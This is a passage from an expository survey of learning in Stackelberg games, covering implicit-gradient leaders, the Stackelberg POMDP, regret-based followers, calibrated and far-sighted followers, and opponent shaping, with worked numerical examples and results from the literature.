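If the payoffs are smooth, the leader can calculate the follower's response instead of waiting for it. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, use the implicit function theorem. At the follower's optimum its own derivative is zero, and this must remain true when x changes slightly. The slope of its response is therefore

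dy/dx = −(∂²U_F/∂x∂y) / (∂²U_F/∂y²).

In the duopoly this is −(−1)/(−2) = −1/2, as before. At each step the follower moves along its own gradient, and the leader moves along its total derivative with a step size that shrinks faster than the follower's. The leader therefore eventually moves so slowly that the follower is always close to its best response, which is where the formula holds. (The duopoly doesn't need the separation, because the slope is −1/2 everywhere.)

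This takes much less computation than retraining the follower for every change, but the leader has to know or estimate the second derivatives of the follower's payoff. With many parameters, the division becomes a matrix inversion. A follower network with a million parameters has a second-derivative matrix with a trillion entries, so in practice the leader has to approximate it.

A leader that misestimates the slope of the follower's response can earn less than one that ignores the response. In Dadgostari and Nazemi's example of two firms, the true slope was −0.5, but a regression on past outputs gave −0.8. A leader in the duopoly that used −0.8 would settle at an output of 0.714 and earn 0.102, compared with 0.111 if it ignored the follower's response.

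The guarantees are also local. For zero-sum games, Fiez and colleagues prove that every stable resting point of their leader's learning process is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. For other games, they show that learning converges to a stable point if it starts close enough to one.

Methods that train the leader by differentiating through the follower's best response assume that this response changes smoothly, which is false in the Letchford-Conitzer game. The leader plays T with probability p, and the follower switches from R to L when p passes 2/3. The follower's response has a slope of zero on either side of the switch, so the computed gradient of the leader's payoff is 1 on both sides. Following this gradient raises p past 2/3 to 1, where the leader gets 2 instead of the 3.67 it could get by stopping at 2/3.

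A gradient method can detect the threshold if the follower responds gradually. Suppose the odds that the follower plays L are e^(10d), where d is its expected payoff from L minus its expected payoff from R. A leader that starts with a low p now stops at about 0.53 and earns 3.50. But a leader that starts above about 0.80 still climbs to 1, because a gradient method only finds a local maximum.

### Followers that respond at once

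Nested training seems to suggest an easy shortcut. If something can compute the follower's best response immediately, the leader could simply play against it and learn from its payoffs. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that this can fail. Their counterexample is a repeated game with these payoffs in each round, the leader's first:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
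| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

The leader always loses a point by defecting, so defecting only makes sense as a threat. The leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the follower's last action. A follower that defects gains one point immediately but loses two in the next round, so it does better to cooperate, and the leader gets 0 per round.

Suppose the leader starts with this policy and the follower responds perfectly. The follower never defects, so the leader never needs to retaliate and doesn't learn what retaliation is worth. If the leader experiments with any other policy, the follower always defects. In those rounds the leader gets −3 from retaliating and −2 from cooperating, so it learns not to retaliate. The follower then defects permanently, and the leader gets −2 per round instead of 0.

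The proof covers tabular Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, and basic policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it preceded higher payoffs. Both assign credit to individual actions, but retaliation benefits the leader only by deterring the follower, in which case the leader never retaliates. Methods that compare whole policies avoid this problem. In Gerstgrasser and Parkes's experiment on a similar game, evolution strategies, which try random variations of the whole policy, learned successfully, while reinforcement learning failed at every learning rate tested.

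### Putting the followers' learning inside the leader's episode

In 2021 Gianluca Brero and co-authors proposed a way to give credit for a threat that the leader never carries out. They called it the Stackelberg POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of one agent acting in an environment that it can see only in part. Gerstgrasser and Parkes extended it to any follower oracle that learns about the leader's policy by asking what it would do in given situations. A follower oracle is a procedure that takes the leader's policy and returns policies for the followers. One training episode for the leader goes as follows:

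1. Reset the followers' learning procedure.
2. Run the procedure. Whenever it needs to know what the leader would do in some situation, show the leader that situation and record its action. The leader gets no reward for answering.
3. Freeze the policies that the followers have learned.
4. Play a new game against them, in which the leader gets its normal payoff.

The leader's learning algorithm treats all this as one episode. In the game above, the procedure queries the leader for its action after a defection. If the leader's answer is to retaliate, the follower cooperates, and the algorithm credits that answer with the good payoffs that come later.

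Gerstgrasser and colleagues give a small example of what happens if the algorithm learns only from the final game. The leader and the follower each choose 0 or 1. The leader gets 2 if the follower chooses 1, and loses 1 if it chooses 1 itself. Before the game, the follower asks the leader for one sample action, which it then copies. If the leader chooses 1 with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − p = p, so it should raise p. But the follower's choice is already fixed by the final game, where choosing 1 only lowers the leader's payoff, so the gradient from that game alone is −1 on average. The sample action contributes +2 to the gradient, which gives the correct total of +1. The two parts correspond to the two terms of the total derivative in the duopoly.

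The construction works only if the leader behaves the same way when it answers questions as when it plays. Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave a leader in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma an extra input that showed whether it was answering or playing. The leader learned to answer as if it played tit-for-tat and then to defect throughout the real game, which is the same false commitment that appears in the influence diagrams. Even a step counter among its inputs can let a neural network tell the two situations apart. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore require the leader's action to depend only on what it has observed in the current game, whether that game is real or part of a question. They prove that the best policy of this kind is also the best commitment against the chosen follower procedure.

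The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find that policy. The followers may need thousands of games to learn, and the leader gets no reward during those games. Gerstgrasser and colleagues help the leader's critic by giving it the followers' internal state during training. For leaders that commit to definite actions, they also reduce the number of questions by storing and reusing each answer.

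### Followers that have learned how to respond

Training new followers in every episode is wasteful when similar leader policies call for similar responses. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower in advance. In each practice game, the follower faces a randomly chosen leader policy and receives that policy's answers to a fixed list of queries as an additional input, so it learns how to respond to many leaders. They then freeze this follower and train the real leader against it, starting every episode with the same queries.

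The experiments used 12 two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, each repeated for ten rounds. Both players remembered only the previous round, so the leader's answers to five questions described its policy completely. The leader reached or nearly reached the theoretical optimum in every game after about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's advance training. An earlier version of the Stackelberg POMDP, in which the follower used Q-learning, needed at least 500,000 steps to converge, and in most of the games it had not converged after 2 million.

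A third method, the Good Shepherd of Balaguer and co-authors, got similar final payoffs after 1.28 billion steps. That suggests a more than 25,000-fold reduction in steps, but they published only their final results, so their leader may have reached this level much earlier. Their method also counts payoffs earned while the followers learn.

After training, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze each leader and trained its follower for another 50 iterations. The follower's payoff didn't improve, so there was no sign that the leader was exploiting an undertrained follower.

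A harder test used *Space Invaders*, an old video game in which the player shoots at descending aliens. In the latest version by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a seller and a buyer each play their own copy of the game. The seller receives five bullets over the course of the game and can use them or offer them to the buyer. Hits are worth ten times as much to the buyer. Before each offer, the seller sets a price and the buyer sets the most it will pay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained 25 leaders in each role:

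| | Seller leads | Buyer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a bullet | 0.656 | 0.235 |
| Seller's payoff | 3.281 | 1.173 |
| Buyer's payoff | 1.019 | 2.425 |

Leadership shifts the price in the leader's favour. The combined payoff is lower when the buyer leads (3.60) than when the seller leads (4.30). The prices and payoffs imply that the seller sold nearly all its bullets in both cases, so the difference must come from the buyer's shooting. Buyers that led seem to have been worse shots than the frozen buyer that followed. The experiment shows that the approach can work with images and continuous prices, but not that it works better than other training methods, because it included none as a baseline.

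### Selling an item and running a marketplace

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also report two experiments in which the followers learn anew under each of the leader's policies. In the first, the leader sells one item to two buyers and wants it to go to the buyer who values it more. Each buyer first sends one of two messages. The leader then approaches the buyers one at a time with a take-it-or-leave-it price, and can use the messages to choose the order and the prices. The buyers use a regret-minimising rule to learn which messages benefit them.

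In the simplest case, the first buyer values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise, and the second values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. Without messages, the leader's best strategy is to offer the item to the second buyer at a price of 0.2, then to the first for free if the second refuses. The item goes to the buyer who values it less only when their values are 1 and 0.4, and its expected value to the recipient is 0.38. With messages, all 25 trained leaders reached 0.44, the maximum possible.

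When each buyer had six possible values, the runs' best checkpoints averaged 0.684, compared with an optimum of 0.650 without messages. A leader that knew the buyers' values would reach 0.694, but none of the 25 runs did. Because the baseline without messages is a weaker type of mechanism, the result is mainly evidence that messages are useful and that a leader can learn to use them.

In the other experiment, two sellers in an online marketplace set prices by Q-learning, which can produce collusive prices even if nobody programmed the sellers to collude. The platform commits to a rule that decides which sellers customers see at each pair of prices. It tries to maximise consumer surplus, the value customers get from the available products minus what they pay, but it can't observe the sellers' production cost, which is either 1.0 or 1.5.

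Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the learned rules with three others. The first showed every seller that charged at most 1.55. The second, the clipped rule, set its price ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below 1.31 or above 1.55. The third was the best of 10,000 randomly chosen rules.

| Display rule | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.464 |
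| Fixed ceiling of 1.55 | 0.643 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Clipped rule | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |
| Learned rules, best six runs | 0.755 |

In their abstract, Gerstgrasser and colleagues highlight that the learned leaders beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4% on average. But that average is below the clipped rule's result, even though the clipped rule has only two numbers to tune, and five of the 25 runs did worse than the fixed ceiling. A platform would have to train several leaders and keep the best, and each leader requires 20,000 runs of seller training.

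The best learned rules can lead Q-learning sellers to an equilibrium more reliably than the clipped rule does. At the low production cost, the clipped rule has a single equilibrium in definite prices, with both sellers charging 1.31. The sellers reached it in only 20 of 25 runs and ended at higher prices in the other five. Under the learned rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined in detail, they reached it every time. The two rules differ only when one seller charges more than the other. The learned rule seems to help by changing what the sellers earn while they are still experimenting. A leader that analysed only the equilibria would miss this advantage, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether it would hold with other kinds of seller.

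### How much data the leader needs

A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to estimate them, and small errors can make it predict the wrong response. Suppose the leader has a safe action with a payoff of 0.5 and a risky one with a payoff of 1 if the follower then goes left and 0 if it goes right. After the risky action, the follower's payoffs from left and right differ by a small amount Δ. With noisy observations, the leader needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to tell which is larger, so about 10,000 if Δ is 0.01 and a million if it is 0.001. If the leader gets it wrong, its payoff is 0.5 lower than it could have been, however small Δ is.

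*Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can avoid this problem. For any number of samples, there is a game with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which the algorithm has at least a one-third chance of falling at least 0.5 short of the best payoff. A wrong guess about the follower's response does little harm in a zero-sum game, because two responses that are nearly tied for the follower are also nearly tied for the leader. In other games, the leader's payoffs from those two responses can be completely different.

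They therefore measure how much of the leader's payoff depends on near-ties. Let φ_ε(a) be the leader's payoff from action a if the follower picks, among all responses within ε of its best, the one that is worst for the leader. The gap is

gap_ε = max_a φ_0(a) − max_a φ_ε(a).

In the example, if left is better for the follower, the gap is 0 when ε is below Δ and 0.5 otherwise. Bai and colleagues give an algorithm that tries every pair of actions equally often and assumes the follower may choose any response that looks nearly optimal. It then picks the leader action whose worst case over those responses is best. With A leader actions and B follower actions, it gets within gap_ε + ε of the optimum using about AB/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can do substantially better in general. For ten actions each, that is about 40,000 samples at ε = 0.05 and a million at ε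 = 0.01.

If the leader's action instead sets up a task of H steps and S states for the follower, the paper's upper bound for small ε is about H⁵S²AB/ε² episodes. Doubling H multiplies this bound by 32, but the paper's lower bound leaves open whether the number of episodes needed must grow that fast. If the payoffs are linear in d known features of the actions, about d²/ε² samples are enough, regardless of the number of actions.

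Watching the follower's choices can be much more informative than estimating its payoffs. In the Letchford-Conitzer game, a leader could try p = 1/2, see R, try 3/4, see L, and continue halving the interval. Ten trials would locate the threshold to within a thousandth. But this works only if the follower always plays its exact best response. Bai and colleagues also point out that, in general, neither kind of information can replace the other.

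Work from 2025 and 2026 gives guarantees for followers that are still learning, under fairly strong conditions. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Frankel and colleagues (2025) bound how long a leader needs if the followers' game is smooth and tends strongly towards one equilibrium, and if each learning step brings the followers closer to it. Approximating the best commitment overall also requires the leader's payoff, including the effect of the followers' response, to have a single well-defined peak. The duopoly satisfies these conditions, since the leader's anticipated profit is x(1 − x)/2, but the Letchford-Conitzer game does not.

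Other results rely on different conditions. Kudo and Akimoto (2025) improve the leader's policy at every step in games with many states, but their method requires a known environment and a single follower whose best response it can compute. Zeng and colleagues (2025) allow infinitely many identical followers and prove convergence to a point where the leader's gradient is zero, which may not be the leader's best commitment.

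### Several equilibria, in training and afterwards

The joint-or-alone game, where two followers decide whether to join the leader, is a harder case. An implicit gradient follows whichever equilibrium the followers currently play, so training with it can fail even when commitment would certainly work. At h = 1.5, a leader that joins with certainty makes both followers join and gets 4. But if the followers are staying alone and the leader joins with a small probability r, its payoff is 1.5(1 − r), so following the gradient lowers r. The followers' bad equilibrium would disappear if r rose above 0.75, but the leader never reaches that point. Nested training would find the better policy if it happened to try r = 1.

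With nested training or the Stackelberg POMDP, each run of the followers' learning ends in one outcome, and the leader maximises its average payoff over many runs. The followers' starting policies and learning rule therefore affect how likely each outcome is to be selected, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose. Thoma and colleagues (2026) make the choice explicit by training the leader against an approximation of the correlated equilibrium with the most randomness. The method of training the follower in advance doesn't yet address equilibrium selection, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues develop it only for a single follower.

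If the deployed followers select equilibria differently from those in training, a commitment that looked good in training may leave the leader worse off than no commitment. At h = 2.25, with learners whose starting propensities to join are spread evenly from 0 to 1, committing to join gives the leader 3.50 on average, compared with 3.02 without a commitment. A leader trained against such followers will therefore commit. If the deployed followers are less inclined to join, with propensities that start between 0 and 0.2, both join only 37.5% of the time, and the leader gets 1.50 instead of the 2.25 it would have had without the commitment.

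Training the follower further against the finished leader, as Gerstgrasser and Parkes did, wouldn't reveal this problem, because followers are already playing best responses whether they all stay alone or all join. A better test is to train new groups of followers from different starting points and with different learning rules, and measure how often each outcome occurs. If the outcome probabilities after a commitment differ from those in training by a total of δ (half the sum of the absolute differences), the leader's expected payoff changes by at most δ times the range of its payoffs. In this example, the probability of joining falls by 0.5 and the payoffs range from 0 to 4, so the expected payoff can fall by at most 2, and it falls by exactly that amount.

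Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a trained leader may exploit errors in its simulated followers and then fail with real ones, and they recommend continued monitoring and retraining. However, retraining weakens the leader's commitment. A follower that expects the leader to update its policy in a month has reason to respond to the expected policy instead of the current one, or to act now in ways that influence the update.

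## How the follower's learning rule changes the value of commitment

Retraining weakens a leader's commitment, but a leader may also change its policy on purpose to exploit how its follower learns. Whether this earns more than the best fixed policy depends on the follower's learning rule. A follower that looks ahead can also manipulate a leader that is still learning.

### External regret and swap regret

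Regret measures how much more a learner would have earned by a specified change to its past play. For external regret, the change is to play one action in every round. For swap regret, the learner may choose a separate replacement for each action it used, such as Right wherever it played Left and Mid wherever it played Right. If u_t(b) is the payoff of action b in round t, and b_t is the action the learner chose, then

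external regret = max_b Σ_t [u_t(b) − u_t(b_t)]

swap regret = max_f Σ_t [u_t(f(b_t)) − u_t(b_t)],

where f is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

Take a learner that starts with Left and then always picks the action with the highest total so far, counting what each action would have paid in rounds when it chose something else:

| Rounds | Left pays | Mid pays | Right pays | Learner plays |
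|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 7 to 10 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Right |

After five rounds, Left has a total of 0.5, so the learner stays with it in round 6 and loses 1. Left's total is now −0.5, so the learner switches to Right for the last four rounds and finishes with −0.5. Playing Mid or Right throughout would have earned 0, so its external regret is 0.5. Its swap regret is 4.5, because Mid would have earned 4 more in the four rounds when it played Right, and Right would have earned 0.5 more in the six rounds when it played Left.

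A learning rule is no-regret if its external regret per round goes to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does, and no-swap-regret if the same is true of its swap regret. The simple rule in the table is neither. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that an opponent who can predict a learner's choice can give that choice a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so any no-regret rule has to randomise. A standard no-regret rule is exponential weights, which plays each action with a probability proportional to a weight that grows with the action's total payoff. In one version, an action's weight doubles each time its payoff is 1, so the learner is twice as likely to play an action with two such payoffs as an action with one.

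Exponential weights is a mean-based learning rule. Over T rounds, a mean-based learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff is more than γT below another's, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Such learners behave much like the one in the table but change actions more gradually.

### What a fixed policy secures

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, given enough rounds. In their proof, the leader adjusts its best commitment slightly so that the response it wants is better for the learner than any other by some margin m. Each round in which the learner plays a different response then adds at least m to its expected regret. The number of such rounds is therefore at most the learner's total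 regret divided by m, and their share of the game shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

In the Letchford-Conitzer game, the margin is 2 − 3p when the leader plays T with probability p, and each wrong response costs the leader two points. Hartline gives a bound on the regret per round of exponential weights, 2h√(ln k / n), for k actions with payoffs between 0 and h over n rounds. With two actions and payoffs up to 2, a leader that balances the margin against the number of wrong responses can guarantee the following:

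| Rounds | Learner's regret per round, at most | Leader's choice of p | Leader's average payoff, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.52 | 3.37 |
| 1 million | 0.0033 | 0.62 | 3.57 |
| 100 million | 0.00033 | 0.65 | 3.64 |

These are worst cases, and a learner would usually settle on R much sooner. The worst-case values approach the Stackelberg value of 3.67 slowly because a leader that keeps a small margin gives the learner little reason to correct its mistakes.

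The theorem requires that the learner have no weakly dominated action, one that some other action or mixture always matches or beats. In the earlier game where the leader hoped for 5 at (B, R), the follower earns nothing from either action while the leader plays B, so it can play L forever without any regret, and the leader then earns nothing.

### The ceiling for no-swap-regret learners

Deng and colleagues also show that against a learner with no swap regret, a leader can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round, apart from an amount that vanishes over time. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has almost no swap regret, then in the rounds where it played some action R, R was almost a best response to the proportions in which the leader played its own actions. The leader therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to a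 mixed strategy with those proportions, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same bound applies to every group, so it applies to the average over all rounds, even if the leader varied its play. As *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) notes, one best reply to such a learner in the long run is to play the Stackelberg strategy every round.

If the learner has only two actions, having no external regret is enough, because the only useful replacement for one action is the other. A no-regret follower in the Letchford-Conitzer game therefore can't be exploited in this way. The same ceiling applies in zero-sum games with any number of actions.

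*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives a converse for games written as payoff tables: a no-regret rule that prevents every leader from earning more than its Stackelberg value must also be no-swap-regret. Hartline notes that games with private information or several moves need stronger conditions.

The leader may also exceed the ceiling for a long time. In an example from Hartline, the leader gets 1 if it plays Up and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets a small amount ε if it answers Up with Right, and 0 otherwise. The Stackelberg value is 0, because a follower that sees Up plays Right. But if ε is 0.01 and the leader always plays Up, a learner that plays Left half the time has a regret of 0.005 per round, while the leader averages 0.5.

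A follower can get this protection from ordinary no-regret rules. Hartline describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that runs one copy of such a rule for each of the follower's actions. For example, the copy for Left learns what the follower should have played when it played Left. The follower picks probabilities that stay the same if it first draws an action and then lets that action's copy choose. With k actions, the basic bound on regret is k times as large as for a single copy, so the follower may need more rounds to learn.

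### Earning more by changing the policy

The payoffs in the ten-round table come from an example by Deng and colleagues, in which a mean-based learner does much worse. With the leader's payoff first, and 0.1 in place of a quantity that they let shrink as the game gets longer, the game is:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

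The leader wants the learner to play Right while the leader plays Bottom, but a fixed policy can't achieve this. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid and the leader gets −2. If the leader plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right, and always 0 when the learner plays Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

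Now let the leader play Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. During the first half, the learner plays Left, whose total rises to 50, while Mid's total falls to −500. After the leader switches, Left's total falls by one point per round and drops below zero after 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, whose total is still 0. Mid is now the best response, but its total is about −450 and takes the remaining 450 rounds to catch up with Right's. The leader earns 2 in each of those rounds, averaging 0.9 over the whole game. A learner using exponential weights would switch less sharply, which would lower this average slightly.

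The learner's total payoff is about 0, the same as if it had played Mid or Right throughout. It has almost no external regret, but its swap regret is 450. A learner that ran a separate copy of the algorithm for each action would do better, because its copy for Right would start with almost no history and immediately learn that Mid yields more.

The leader has to know roughly how long the game will last. If it keeps playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner moves to Mid, and the leader loses its whole gain in another 450 rounds. Because Left's total is now −450, the leader would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each, before the learner returned to Left. It could instead keep its gain by playing Top slightly more than half the time, which earns it about 0 from then on.

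The same weakness appears in auctions. Hartline reports a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller can extract a mean-based buyer's full surplus, meaning everything the buyer is willing to pay. If the buyer values each item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, a fixed price of either 1 or 2 earns the seller an average of 1 per round, while the full surplus averages 1.5.

The leader's best plan against a mean-based learner is hard to compute in general. Deng and colleagues describe such a learner by its running totals, one per action. The leader pushes these totals up or down until a different one is highest, and must find the most profitable path through the possible totals. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee the leader a payoff within a certain fixed amount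 per round of the best sequence of pure actions. This holds even if the leader knows all the payoffs and the learning rule, and may randomise. Earlier work had shown such a result for exponential weights, and theirs covers a broad class of mean-based rules.

The proof uses games in which the leader must prepare an opportunity before it can profit from it, as it does by playing Top above. Preparing two incompatible opportunities makes other actions attractive to the learner, which limits the leader's reward. Finding the best plan therefore amounts to finding the largest set of compatible opportunities, a well-known hard problem. These games have many actions, so the result doesn't show that planning against a follower is hard in a game with three actions. Planning is much easier in zero-sum games, where a leader that best responds to the learner's current probabilities in every round gets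 within the learner's regret of the best possible total.

### Whether learning is the right choice

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) asks when two players would both be content to use no-swap-regret rules. When both use such rules, their average play ends up close to a correlated equilibrium. In the Letchford-Conitzer game this means (T, L), because T is always better for the leader, and the leader gets 2. It would get nearly 3.67 by committing instead of learning. The paper proves that in almost all games without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, at least one player gains by replacing its learning rule with its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an exception, because commitment adds nothing there. The Letchford-Conitzer game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, so having one isn't enough to make mutual learning stable.

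They also calculate the most a leader could earn against any no-regret learner, by maximising the leader's payoff over all joint patterns of play that leave the learner without external regret. In the Top and Bottom game this maximum is about 1.05. To reach it, the leader plays Top in 10 of every 21 rounds, and the learner answers Top with Left and Bottom with Right. The learner averages about 0.05, the same as it would get from always playing Mid, so it has no external regret. Few learners would play this way. Brown and colleagues construct a rule that follows an agreed schedule as long as the leader does, and switches to an ordinary no-regret rule if the leader departs from the schedule too often.

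Mean-based learners can be harder to exploit than some other no-regret learners. A no-regret learner may sometimes play an action that is always worse than another if it earns enough in other rounds to make up for it, but a mean-based learner almost never does. Brown and colleagues give a game in which the leader can therefore earn no more than its Stackelberg value against mean-based learners, but could earn more against a learner using some other no-regret rule.

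All these results assume that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. A mean-based learner is easier to exploit in that case, but it can be much harder to lead when the leader doesn't know its payoffs. To find out how the learner responds to a new policy, the leader may have to play that policy until it outweighs the whole history. If every test doubles the length of the history, twenty tests take about a million times as long as the first. Brown and colleagues construct games where finding the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based rule, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. Rules that keep regret low over every stretch of the game, such as online gradient descent, also respond quickly enough for efficient tests.

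### Followers with calibrated forecasts

A follower may also forecast the leader's policy and respond to the forecast. Calibrated forecasts are right on average. For example, the leader plays T in about 70% of the rounds in which the follower forecasts T with probability 0.7. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) uses a weaker condition. It groups rounds by the response that the forecast leads to, and requires only that the average forecast in each group match the leader's average policy in those rounds.

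The mean-based learner in the Top and Bottom game fails this test. Choosing the action with the highest total is the same as forecasting that the leader will play Top as often as it has so far. In the 450 rounds when the learner plays Right, the leader never plays Top, but this forecast falls only from 91% to 50% and averages 66%.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a leader's average payoff against a calibrated follower can't exceed its Stackelberg value in the long run. After any finite number of rounds, the average can exceed that value by at most the product of the leader's highest payoff, the number of actions each player has, and the calibration error. In the Letchford-Conitzer game, this bound is 16 times the error, so with an error of 0.001 the leader can average at most 0.016 per round above its Stackelberg value, if the follower breaks ties by a fixed rule. A follower calibrated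 in this sense also has no swap regret.

They also prove that a leader can reach its Stackelberg value without knowing the follower's payoffs, provided that a reasonably wide range of policies leads to the response it wants. The leader first tests policies, holding each one long enough for the follower's forecasts to adjust. Then it commits to a policy with a safety margin, so that small forecasting errors don't change the response. The guaranteed convergence is slow, however. One term in their general bound on the leader's shortfall shrinks only about as fast as T^(−1/14), where T is the number of rounds, so halving that term takes more than 16,000 times as many rounds.

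With this approach, the leader doesn't need to know exactly how the follower learns. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that in some earlier models, even the size of the follower's learning steps can greatly affect the leader's payoff.

### The slower player leads

In many repeated interactions, nobody has decided who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), by Zrnic and colleagues, links the roles of leader and follower to how often each side updates. In strategic classification, an institution trains a model to classify people, and they change their behaviour to get a better result. A bank that retrains its credit model once a year leads, because applicants have time to work out what it rewards. If the bank retrained every night while applicants took months to change their habits, the applicants would lead and the bank would follow.

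As in the duopoly, the slower player benefits from being slow only if it judges each policy by what it earns after the other player has adapted.

In a model that Zrnic and colleagues base on logistic regression, people never do worse by leading than by following the institution, and they may do better. When they follow, they shift their features as far as they can in the direction the classifier rewards. If they lead and commit to that same shift, the institution's best response is the classifier it would have chosen as leader, so they get the same outcome.

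The conflict is sharper in the Letchford-Conitzer game, where both players prefer to be the slower learner. If the row player is slower and commits well, it gets 3.67 and the column player gets 0.67. If the column player is slower, the row player plays T whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses L. The row player then gets 2 and the column player gets 1. Each player therefore has a reason to put off updating.

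Commitment sometimes harms people outside the game. Hartline describes markets where sellers would charge low prices if they all chose competitively. If one seller commits to a high price, the others' best response is to charge moderately high prices, so every seller earns more and customers pay more. The followers haven't colluded, since each is only doing the best it can.

### Followers that look ahead

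*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies leaders who don't know their follower's payoffs and have to learn from its responses. A follower that cares about future rounds may accept a worse payoff now to mislead the leader and do better later.

Suppose the leader in the Letchford-Conitzer game searches for the follower's threshold by halving the interval, as before, and after five tests commits to the highest probability of T that produced R. An honest follower's threshold is two thirds, but a deceptive one acts as if it were 0.1:

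| Test | Honest follower: chance of T, response | Payoff | Deceptive follower: chance of T, response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, R | 1.00 | 0.50, L | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75, L | 0.75 | 0.25, L | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63, R | 0.75 | 0.13, L | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.69, L | 0.69 | 0.06, R | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.66, R | 0.69 | 0.09, R | 1.81 |
| Every later round | 0.66, R | 0.69 | 0.09, R | 1.81 |

By the fifth test, the deceptive follower has earned more in total than the honest one. From then on it gets 1.81 per round instead of 0.69, while the leader gets 3.09 instead of 3.66. But exaggerating too much would lower the follower's payoff. If it answered every policy with L, the leader would play T, and the follower would get only 1.

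A no-regret guarantee doesn't rule out this deception. The deceptive follower loses about 3.4 points in the first three tests compared with best responding, and nothing afterwards. Over 10,000 rounds, its external and swap regret are each only about 0.0003 per round. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes this kind of trade-off as a regret budget that a learner can use to counter a leader's exploration.

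Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues reduce the problem to a more familiar one, where the follower cares only about the current round but sometimes makes small errors in its response. The leader then needs a learning method that tolerates small errors. The leader can keep them small by reacting slowly, because a follower that discounts the future gains little from influencing a distant decision.

For example, suppose the follower's discount factor is 0.9. Its payoffs lie between 0 and 2, so its future gains are worth at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the leader waits 50 rounds before acting on a response, this limit falls to 20 × 0.9^50, or about 0.1, and the follower won't give up more than that to mislead the leader. Since the payoffs from R and L differ by 2 − 3p, the follower will lie only when p is within about 0.034 of the true threshold, and the leader loses very little.

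The five tests now take about 250 rounds. If the follower were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, the leader would have to wait about 750 rounds after each response for the same protection, so it matters how many tests the leader needs. In games where a defender divides its guards among n targets, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues reduce the number of tests from roughly n³ to roughly n.

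### Shaping the follower's updates

Unlike a fixed commitment, opponent shaping works on the follower's updates while it is still learning. If the follower's policy is y and its learning rate is η, a simple version chooses the leader's policy x to maximise

U_L(x, y + η ∂U_F/∂y),

which is the leader's payoff after one more step of the follower's learning. The leader then chooses again from the follower's new position.

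Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yang and colleagues that designs incentives similarly. It evaluates the outcome after a limited update to the agents' current policies and calculates how changing the incentives would have altered that update. The agents continue learning from their current policies, so these need not be an equilibrium response to the incentives.

Switching from Top to Bottom is also a kind of shaping, planned over the whole game, and it is risky because it relies on the follower using a particular learning rule. If the follower instead runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, it will typically move to Mid soon after it leaves Left, and the leader will average about −0.9. A leader that always played Top would get close to 0 against any no-regret learner. Shaping can therefore give the leader a higher payoff than commitment, but only if the leader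 is right about how the follower learns.

### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

An outside mediator can also steer learners by paying them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues report a result by Zhang and colleagues for a mediator that knows the players' payoffs. The mediator can steer no-regret learners to a chosen pure-strategy equilibrium with total payments that grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round goes to zero. To reach correlated equilibria in general, it must also recommend actions to the players.

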